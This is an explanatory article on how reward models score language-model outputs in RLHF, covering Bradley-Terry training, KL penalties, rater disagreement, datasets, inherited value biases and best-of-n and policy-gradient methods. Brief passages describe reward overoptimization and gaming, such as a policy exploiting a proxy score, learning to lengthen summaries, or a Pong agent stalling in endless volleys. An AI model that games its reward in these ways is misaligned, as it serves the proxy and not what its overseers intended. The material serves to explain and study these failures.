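# Reward models as selection filters in reinforcement learning from human feedback

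## What a reward model does in training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, today mostly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks and gives any answer to a prompt a single score. The language model then generates many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

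All this happens after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert's (2025) book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then went on to executive orders, a gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an open model trained further with RLHF and other methods, answered in two sentences.

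That later training now includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards alongside RLHF. Verifiable rewards suit tasks like mathematics, where a program can check the result. Reward models trained on human choices matter most for tasks without such a check, which include much of what people ask language models to do.

### Why a model does the scoring

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a formula that turns behavior into a number. In a video game, the reward can be the points on the screen, but many tasks have no ready-made score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how anyone would write it. Designers can write a rough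 formula instead, but then the robot often maximizes the formula without doing what they wanted.

The same problem arises with text. Researchers on automatic summarization long relied on ROUGE, a metric that compares the wording of a machine-written summary with that of a human-written one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with the choices of human labelers. On pairs of summaries from conventionally trained models, ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57% of the time. On pairs from the paper's own better model, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the paper's reward models still agreed with the labelers 62% of the time. Training a model to imitate human-written summaries has a different flaw, because the training objective treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym as the same sort of error.

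People can usually pick the better of two summaries even though they can't write down the rule for doing so. They don't score every summary in training, mostly because there are far too many. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the reinforcement learning stage used one million episodes, each consisting of one summary and one score. The human dataset held 64,832 comparisons, and collecting those alone took thousands of hours of labelers' time.

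Human grading would also slow training down. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions, using about 256,000 episodes in batches of 512 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). That makes 500 batches, each sampled from the model after it had been updated on the previous batch. With human graders, training would have stopped 500 times to wait for 512 new grades. A reward model can grade each batch in the time it takes to run a neural network.

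### One prompt through the loop

Stiennon and colleagues print a Reddit post in which a nervous twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is the next day. He met the girl at a festival, and they are going to cycle half an hour to the beach. The task is to summarize the post in fewer than 48 tokens.

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the team further trained a pretrained model on Reddit posts from a filtered collection of 123,169, each paired with its author's summary. The resulting model's summary of the beach post mentions the date, the beach and the request for advice, but leaves out that this is a first date and that the man is nervous.

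In reinforcement learning, this model is called the *policy*. It is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, so ten requests for a summary of the post can produce ten different summaries, some more likely than others. Before starting reinforcement learning, the team kept an unchanged copy of the model, called the *reference policy*, to measure how far the policy drifts from it.

Next, a human labeler compares two summaries of the post and picks one. The candidates come from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the original human-written summaries. For example, the labeler might pick a summary that mentions the first date over one that doesn't. That choice becomes one record in the dataset.

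To build the reward model, the team started again from the supervised model and added an output layer that produces a single number, the score. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts the model so that the gap between two summaries' scores predicts the odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful at this point, so the team shifted all the scores to make the human-written summaries average zero.

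Reinforcement learning can now start, and from here no person takes part in the scoring. The policy receives the beach post and samples a complete summary, called a *rollout*. The reward model receives the post and the summary and returns one number for the whole summary. Suppose it returns 1.2 for a summary that mentions the first date and the nerves, and −0.3 for a flat one (the numbers are invented). The training algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make the first summary more probable and the second less probable, and moves on to another post.

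Training doesn't repeat a single prompt very often. InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes drew on about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight rollouts per prompt, so much of the change in the model's answer to one prompt has to come from updates made on other prompts.

After this training, the policy's summary of the beach post opens "Going on my first ever date tomorrow" and mentions the cycling and the nerves. Over the whole test set, labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Some of the gain came from length, since labelers liked longer summaries and the policy learned to produce them. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, controlling for length lowered the preference rate from about 70% to about 65%.

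### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Left to chase the score alone, the policy could drift into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from each score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π(y|x) the probability that the current policy gives the answer, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the reference policy gives it. The KL coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty, and a smaller λ means stronger selection. The logarithm in the formula, averaged over the current policy's answers, is the *KL divergence* from the reference policy, in units called nats.

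A toy case makes the quantity easier to grasp. Suppose only two summaries of the beach post are possible, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The KL divergence is then

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats.

Raising A's probability to 0.99 gives a divergence of about 0.64 nats. If the reference policy had given A a probability of only 0.01, reaching 0.99 would give a divergence of about 4.5 nats, seven times as much. Promoting a rare answer therefore carries a larger penalty than promoting a common one. The size of the penalty depends on λ. With λ at 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the penalty for 4.5 nats is 0.09 points, which a modest advantage in the reward model's score would outweigh.

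The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output near the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

### Proxy, gold and filter

The reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, the number that training optimizes. The *gold reward* is the standard for judging the result, either people's own judgments or, in cheaper experiments, those of a stronger model used in their place. For the Reddit summaries, the gold reward was the labelers' preference. OpenAI described its reward model as "only a proxy for human preferences" because the model had seen few comparisons, all from a narrow range of summaries. The proxy and gold rewards rise together for a while, but with enough further training the gold reward starts to fall, which is called *overoptimization*.

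Human preference labels may not deserve to be called a gold standard. InstructGPT's labelers, a team of about 40 contractors following OpenAI's instructions, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of particular people, mostly the labelers and the researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values in general.

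The reward model is a *filter* because it only scores text that the policy generates. Training uses each score to raise or lower the probability of the output that received it. If no sampled summary ever mentions the man's nerves, the reward model cannot give a high score to one that does.

A reward model acts as a filter during training, when its scores change the policy's behavior. The developer usually ships the policy without it. Filters in everyday software, by contrast, block things. OpenAI, for example, ran content filters on its commercial service to catch unsafe answers from models already in use.

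There is an exact version of the idea. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result about the policy that would strike the best possible balance between score and KL penalty:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal end point reweights the reference policy, multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its score. In the toy case, a score gap of about 1.4 times λ turns even odds into four to one. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score. But language models give almost any string some tiny probability, so the practical limit is whether an answer ever appears among the rollouts.

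The filter metaphor also fits less well when selection is repeated. After many updates, a phrase that appeared in one rollout in a hundred can appear in most of them, and the policy then produces outputs that the reference policy hardly ever produced. There is some dispute about how much of the final behavior was present before this training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert has argued for a similar view of post-training in general, but now expects it to hold mainly for lighter training recipes, because the leading developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning.

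### Where the method came from

The 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used simulated robots and Atari games, not language. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip they liked better. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

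The same paper describes an early failure of a reward model. When the researchers trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of a run and never updated it, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical volleys.

OpenAI applied the method to language two years later. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) used 60,000 human labels for summarization. The labelers preferred sentences copied whole from the source text, so the models learned to copy. For its 2020 summarization project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own.

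InstructGPT extended the task from summaries to any request customers typed. For the first stage, labelers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. For the second, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its commercial service, the first time it had used its alignment research in a product. ChatGPT then made the method widely known.

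Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the reweighting formula to derive direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparison data with a classification loss. The loss raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, although the policy's own probabilities serve as an implicit reward model.

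Developers who keep the separate reward model first have to turn comparisons into a score that stays accurate on answers no person has compared. Then they have to use the scores to change the policy, and work out whether those changes favor particular answers, general habits, or something closer to motives. They also have to decide how hard to optimize, which determines how much of the reward model's error ends up in the policy. Some of that error comes from the raters, and a reward model that predicts its raters well will reproduce their mistakes. Developers then have to test the reward model, trace its effects on the policy, and finally make it harder to exploit.

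## Training the reward model on human comparisons

How well a reward model scores new answers depends on the prompts, answers and raters used to create its training data, on the loss function that fits its scores to the raters' choices, and on the language model it started from.

### Choosing prompts and answers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's web interface. They removed near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts from any one user, and put different users in the training and test sets. The mix reflected what those customers wanted. About 46% of the requests asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and 4% asked for a summary. Over 96% of the data was in English.

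The choice of answers matters too, because a comparison can only reveal preferences about ways the two answers differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model only produces secular replies, the raters' choices can't show which kind each rater wants.

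To find out how common this is, the team surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person chose among four answers to everyday prompts, three of which the researchers had picked by hand to differ in values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers clustered around secular values and self-expression and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model answered a prompt four times independently, the set included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single response raised that to 60%.

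Zhang and colleagues also trained models on both kinds of answer set, using GPT-4o in place of the raters to choose answers according to one value at a time. Training on independently sampled answers barely moved the models toward that value, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models trained on deliberately varied answers beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

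### Instructing the raters

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected a recent dataset. For each prompt, two models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer, and three to five raters independently compared the two. Raters chose among three degrees of preference for either answer, with no neutral option, or marked both answers as invalid. They explained each choice in a sentence or two. They could check facts on the internet, but NVIDIA did not allow them to use language models. Those rating code also had to consider whether it had enough comments to be readable.

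Instructions like these shape what the reward model learns. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, even where a user requested something potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the finished policy was judged by different priorities from those the reward model had learned.

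The company that supplies the raters may also affect the comparisons. In NVIDIA's data, raters managed by Scale AI mostly expressed a clear preference, while those managed by Translated, who handled the multilingual prompts, judged the answers to be nearly tied much more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their raters differently, but note that the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, making the answers closer in quality.

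### Replacing the output layer

A language model turns the text it has read so far into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Its output layer then converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine which token comes next. A reward model has no use for a next token. Developers therefore remove the output layer and attach a *scalar head*, which multiplies each number in the final hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

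r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state after the model has read prompt x and answer y, and w is the list of weights in the new head. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that these weights start out random. Training then adjusts them together with the rest of the network. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the head adds only 4,096 weights to a model that may have billions. Nearly everything the reward model can detect in an answer therefore starts out as something the language model already represented.

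The design has hardly changed since InstructGPT. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) still describe it as standard in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, but object that it gives a single number with no measure of its uncertainty.

The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because this saved computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

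### Deriving the loss

A rater's choice gives an order, and the head produces a number. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. It gives each answer a strength of e raised to the power of its score, and makes an answer's chance of winning its share of the combined strength:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) leaves an expression that depends only on the gap between the scores:

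P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to 100%.

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Maximizing a product is the same as minimizing the sum of negative logarithms, so each comparison contributes

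loss = −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that training the reward model on human comparisons is ordinary logistic regression on differences between scores.

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to one summary of the beach post and 0.2 to another. The gap is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the rater will choose the first summary. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chooses the first summary, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chooses the second.

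The slope of the loss determines how strongly each choice changes the scores. Its size is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. The expected choice therefore widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, and the unexpected one narrows it with a weight of 0.73. If many raters judge this pair and 73% of them pick the first summary, the two effects cancel and the gap stays at 1. An unexpected choice always has the larger effect, whether the rater noticed something the model's scores didn't reflect or clicked the wrong button.

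Most datasets have only one label per pair, so widening the gap between the two answers' scores always lowers the loss on that pair slightly. Other comparisons of similar answers limit the gap, because the same network produces all the scores.

Each of InstructGPT's rankings covers four to nine answers and so yields between 6 and 36 pairs to compare. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. They fixed the problem by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, which also let the network process each answer only once.

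### What a score means

Adding 10 to both summaries' scores doesn't change the formula's result, because the gap between them is still 1. Comparisons therefore can't show whether an answer is good in absolute terms, since two poor answers can have the same scores as two excellent ones.

Raters also only compare answers to the same prompt, so the loss would stay the same if every summary of the beach post gained 10 points and every answer to a question about taxes lost 5. Hong and colleagues describe the result as a separate Bradley-Terry model for each prompt, with one network producing the scores for all of them. The shared network may happen to produce scores that are comparable across prompts, but the comparisons don't require it to. A summary of the beach post that scores 1.2 therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer to the tax question that scores 0.9.

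The size of the gap between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one. Doubling every score would turn a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raise that probability from 73% to 88%.

The model makes two strong assumptions. One is that all answers to a prompt lie on a single scale of quality. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model adds the two gaps in score and predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. Real choices can instead form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) notes that cycles tend to appear when answers differ in style but hardly in substance, when a task has several defensible best answers, or when different groups of raters conflict. If each win in the cycle occurs 70% of the time, the best the model can do is give all three answers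 the same score and predict 50% for every pair, which loses the preferences the raters reported.

The other assumption is that the noise in people's choices depends only on the gap, so a careful expert and a tired contractor should make surprising choices equally often on the same pair. Some noise does come from within a single person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, ten participants returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The sample is small, but the researchers found judgments of "slightly better" unreliable enough to leave them out of their later tests. Differences between people are harder for the Bradley-Terry model to handle than differences within one person.

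### When groups of raters disagree

If half the raters always prefer the religious reply to the grieving user and the other half always prefer the secular one, each reply wins 50% of the time and the fitted reward gap is zero. It would also be zero if every rater found the replies equally good and flipped a coin. With a 70/30 split, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether the raters belong to two firm camps or all share the same mild leaning. The reward model isn't given the raters' identities, so its scores don't distinguish these cases.

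In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information *hidden context*. They imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Poorer users may be unable to afford college without the grant.

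Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of value when an answer covers the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Covering the grant is then worth 1.2 points on average. But users report only which answer they prefer, not how much they prefer it, so the answer that omits the grant wins 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it ln 4, or about 1.4, higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers equally likely to be compared, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. The Borda count is an old voting rule with known oddities, and the reward model has the same ones.

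For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. But A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A. It would have scored A above B if C had not been sampled.

Raters who understand this can exploit it. If the 60% falsely report that C is better than B, B's average drops to 40% and A ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

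The example also shows that developers can change the reward model's ranking by changing which answers they sample, even if nobody's opinion changes. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) works out what reward the Bradley-Terry loss produces when the compared answers come from best-of-n sampling. How well a reward model can learn from limited data depends partly on how well the comparisons connect the answers. If answer A has been compared only with B, and C only with D, the data don't determine the difference in reward between A and C.

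One way to expose disagreement is to have the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models and tested them on data from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward models were not given information about which goal each rater had used. The range widened where the two goals conflicted. Scoring such answers cautiously made the reward model much less likely to give the higher score to answers in which a chatbot had given in to a harmful request.

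### Rater agreement and reward model accuracy

The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so this early reward model had to learn from some conflicting judgments. OpenAI hired a second group without a screening test and did not use their choices for training. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had learned something the labelers shared, although all the labelers had passed the same screening test.

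The reward model's 72% accuracy is closer to the maximum possible than it may seem, because labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally difficult, that agreement rate would mean that each labeler picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time, and no model could exceed 84% accuracy. If labelers instead all agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the ceiling would be 72.6%, and the reward model would already have roughly reached it. The agreement rate alone does not determine where the ceiling lies between these two values.

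In the earlier summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found that asking several people about the same pair increased agreement with the researchers. On pairs with enough shared labels, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. The reward model became less accurate when the team dropped choices that labelers had marked as uncertain, and it did not improve when the team left out the labelers with the lowest agreement rates.

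High agreement among raters doesn't make their labels correct, since raters can share a bias toward long or flattering answers. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned against using the same people to label the training data and evaluate the model. Such an evaluation can show that the model fits those people's judgments, but not that the judgments reflect what the developers care about.

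### Preference datasets since 2025

Some later public datasets have more raters per pair, some have a wider range of raters, and one is far larger than the rest.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Judgments per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | 169,352 | 115 | One |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 | 1,500 | One |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (NVIDIA, 2025) | 40,476 | Over 6,400 | Three to five |
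| Community Alignment (Meta, 2025) | 233,319 | 3,603 | At least ten on 2,582 prompts |
| SynPref-40M (Skywork AI, 2025) | 40 million | Mostly language models | Varies |

Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset from deliberately varied answers. Its raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Some prompts each have judgments from at least ten people, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. MultiPref, a smaller dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), has four judgments for each of its 10,461 pairs, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers.

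Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA removed much of the disagreement from their dataset. For each pair, they kept the three judgments closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. They report an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but they measured it after this filtering, so raters' agreement on the original pairs must have been lower.

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public collections. In over 99% of the comparisons, a language model had written the prompt, the answers or both. The researchers then looked for the labels worth keeping.

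In the first stage, human annotators checked a small set of pairs. For each pair, a language model had written a guideline on what a good answer should contain. The annotators could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues then trained a reward model on machine-labeled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. When it misjudged a pair, they searched their collection for similar pairs and had language models label them, with human-checked examples in the prompt. They repeated this for eight rounds, covering fewer than a million pairs.

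The second stage filtered the other 39 million or so pairs automatically. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. They kept a pair when its original label matched that model's prediction and also matched either the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage or the label given by the language models. About 26 million pairs remained.

Curation mattered more than volume. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. With curation, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for filtering by people. In a separate test, annotators raised the score by 0.4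 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had the guidelines and search tools.

These results seem to conflict with those of Stiennon and colleagues, who gained nothing by filtering. The difference is probably due to the quality of the labels before filtering. The 2020 labels came from contractors whom OpenAI had trained and kept checking, while the 2025 collection included many labels that language models had produced with no such checks.

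Because the guidelines give annotators a machine-written list of desirable qualities to follow, the labels no longer simply record which answer annotators like. When annotators relabeled the human-checked pairs without help from language models, they matched the original label on 81% of objective questions and 76% of subjective ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences, and their annotators discarded pairs with no clear winner. Nearly three quarters of the full collection is requests for information or help with code, and only 4% is creative writing. The collection therefore gives a reward model plenty of evidence about which answer is correct, but much less about taste.

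### What the base model brings with it

Even 26 million comparisons cover a tiny part of what a language model can write. For all other text, the score depends on how the reward model generalizes from its training. The reward model began as a language model that already had biases from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those biases remain after training on human comparisons.

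Their method, *exhaustive token search*, has the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers then rank the tokens by score. Because they test every token instead of sampling answers, they can be certain which one-token answer scores highest. In earlier work, the group compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

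The 2026 study tested ten leading open reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. It used 54 versions of the prompt, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The researchers classified single words using a psychology dictionary with categories for agency (individual goals, as in "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed.

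The effect sizes were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages differed by about four tenths of the typical spread. The two groups' rankings still overlapped a good deal. The difference was clearer among the ten highest-scoring tokens, where Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

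The ten reward models differed in size and other ways besides their base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the language models themselves. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion words, in both their pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions.

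They then trained their own pairs of reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of those two models, using the same data, settings and Bradley-Terry loss within each pair. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons collected by Skywork, and other pairs on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection. They saved the Skywork-trained models every 1,000 steps to track the gap, which was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

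More data helped, and its source made little difference. In these experiments, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models. But a reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, leaned even further toward communion than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another research group's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That group had used a training method designed to preserve the language model's original abilities, which may have preserved its preferences too.

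One limit of the evidence is that few real answers are one word long, although the group's earlier work found similar patterns in longer answers. Christian and colleagues expect the bias to reach policies trained on these scores, but they measured it only in the reward models. Their own training experiments used only small models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters. When they compared the Llama and Gemma language models directly, the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size.

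If the bias carries over, the KL penalty won't remove it. The formula for the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. A developer who builds both the policy and the reward model on Llama may therefore introduce the same preference twice, once through each factor.

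## Turning scores into changes in the policy

Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the beach post. Summary A mentions the first date and the man's nerves, and the reward model scores it 2.0. Summary B mentions only the first date and scores 1.0. Summaries C and D are flat, and each scores 0.5. A developer can use these scores in several ways. The simplest is to show the user summary A and leave the policy unchanged. The most elaborate is to adjust the probability of every token in all four summaries.

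### Keeping the best answer

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the policy's parameters, so the selection has no effect on later requests. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, which cost more because they require extra computation for each answer the user reads.

Although nothing has been trained, users now see a different distribution of answers, and a short argument gives its formula. Take any answer, and let u be the probability that a fresh answer from the policy scores lower. The median answer has u = 0.5. For the chosen answer to win, one of the n draws must produce it and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the one that produces it, and each of the others scores lower with probability u. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the answer's probability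 by

n · u^(n−1)

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the same result. With n = 4, the very best answers become four times as likely, the median answer half as likely, and an answer at the 10th percentile 1/250 as likely. Only answers above roughly the 63rd percentile become more likely.

The KL divergence from the reference policy is the logarithm of this factor, averaged over the winning answers:

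KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The middle step works because ln u averages −1/n among the winners. The result is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went up to n = 60,000, which is still only about 10 nats because ten times as many samples never adds more than 2.3 nats.

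The formula assumes that scores never tie and that no single answer is very likely. Otherwise it gives an upper limit on the divergence, which Mroueh (2024) proved under fairly general conditions in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. This limit can be far above the actual divergence. If a policy only ever gives two answers, each half the time, best-of-4 returns the better one 15 times out of 16, and the divergence is 0.46 nats. With best-of-1,000, the divergence still can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a more accurate estimate for such cases.

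### Fine-tuning on the best samples

Rejection sampling starts the same way, but then trains the policy on the winners. The loss is the one from supervised fine-tuning, applied to the policy's own summary:

loss = −ln π(A|x)

Training raises the probability of A. B, C and D lose probability only because the total must stay at one. The update would be the same if A had beaten B by only 0.01 points, and if all four summaries were bad, the policy would still train on the least bad one.

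Lambert reports that successful versions sample 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Some developers keep the best answer to each prompt, while others pool all the answers and keep the highest-scoring ones overall. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers each, the five highest-scoring answers include two to one prompt and none to another. Pooling makes sense only if scores are comparable across prompts, which training on comparisons within a prompt doesn't guarantee. If all the answers to one prompt score high, they can displace answers to other prompts.

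The code that accompanies Lambert's book includes a control that fine-tunes another copy of the model on samples picked at random from the same pool. If the copy trained on high-scoring samples does no better than this one, selecting samples by reward score didn't help.

Meta used rejection sampling for its Llama 2 Chat models in 2023. Lambert calls the method one of the most widely used and least documented in preference fine-tuning. GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from 2025, was trained with both reinforcement learning and expert iteration, which repeats the cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning.

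### Weighting every sample by its score

Policy gradient methods use all four summaries. Their aim is to raise the policy's average score:

J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y)

The sum runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it directly. But the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇ln π(y|x)

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so we can estimate it from a sample. The term ∇ln π(y|x) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make answer y more likely. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples some answers, computes this direction for each, and weights it by the answer's score.

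Applied as written, the formula pushes up the probability of all four summaries, with weights of 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B, and 0.5 each for C and D. Over enough samples this works, because summaries like A get the strongest push and take probability from the rest. In a single batch, though, it is very noisy, since even a flat summary gains probability just because the policy sampled it. The zero point of the scores is also arbitrary. Adding 10 to each score would change the weights to 12, 11, 10.5 and 10.5, which hardly distinguish the summaries.

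The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the score:

update ∝ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ln π(y|x)

The difference r − b is the *advantage*. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the average update unchanged, because the policy's probabilities always add up to one:

Σ π(y|x) · ∇ln π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

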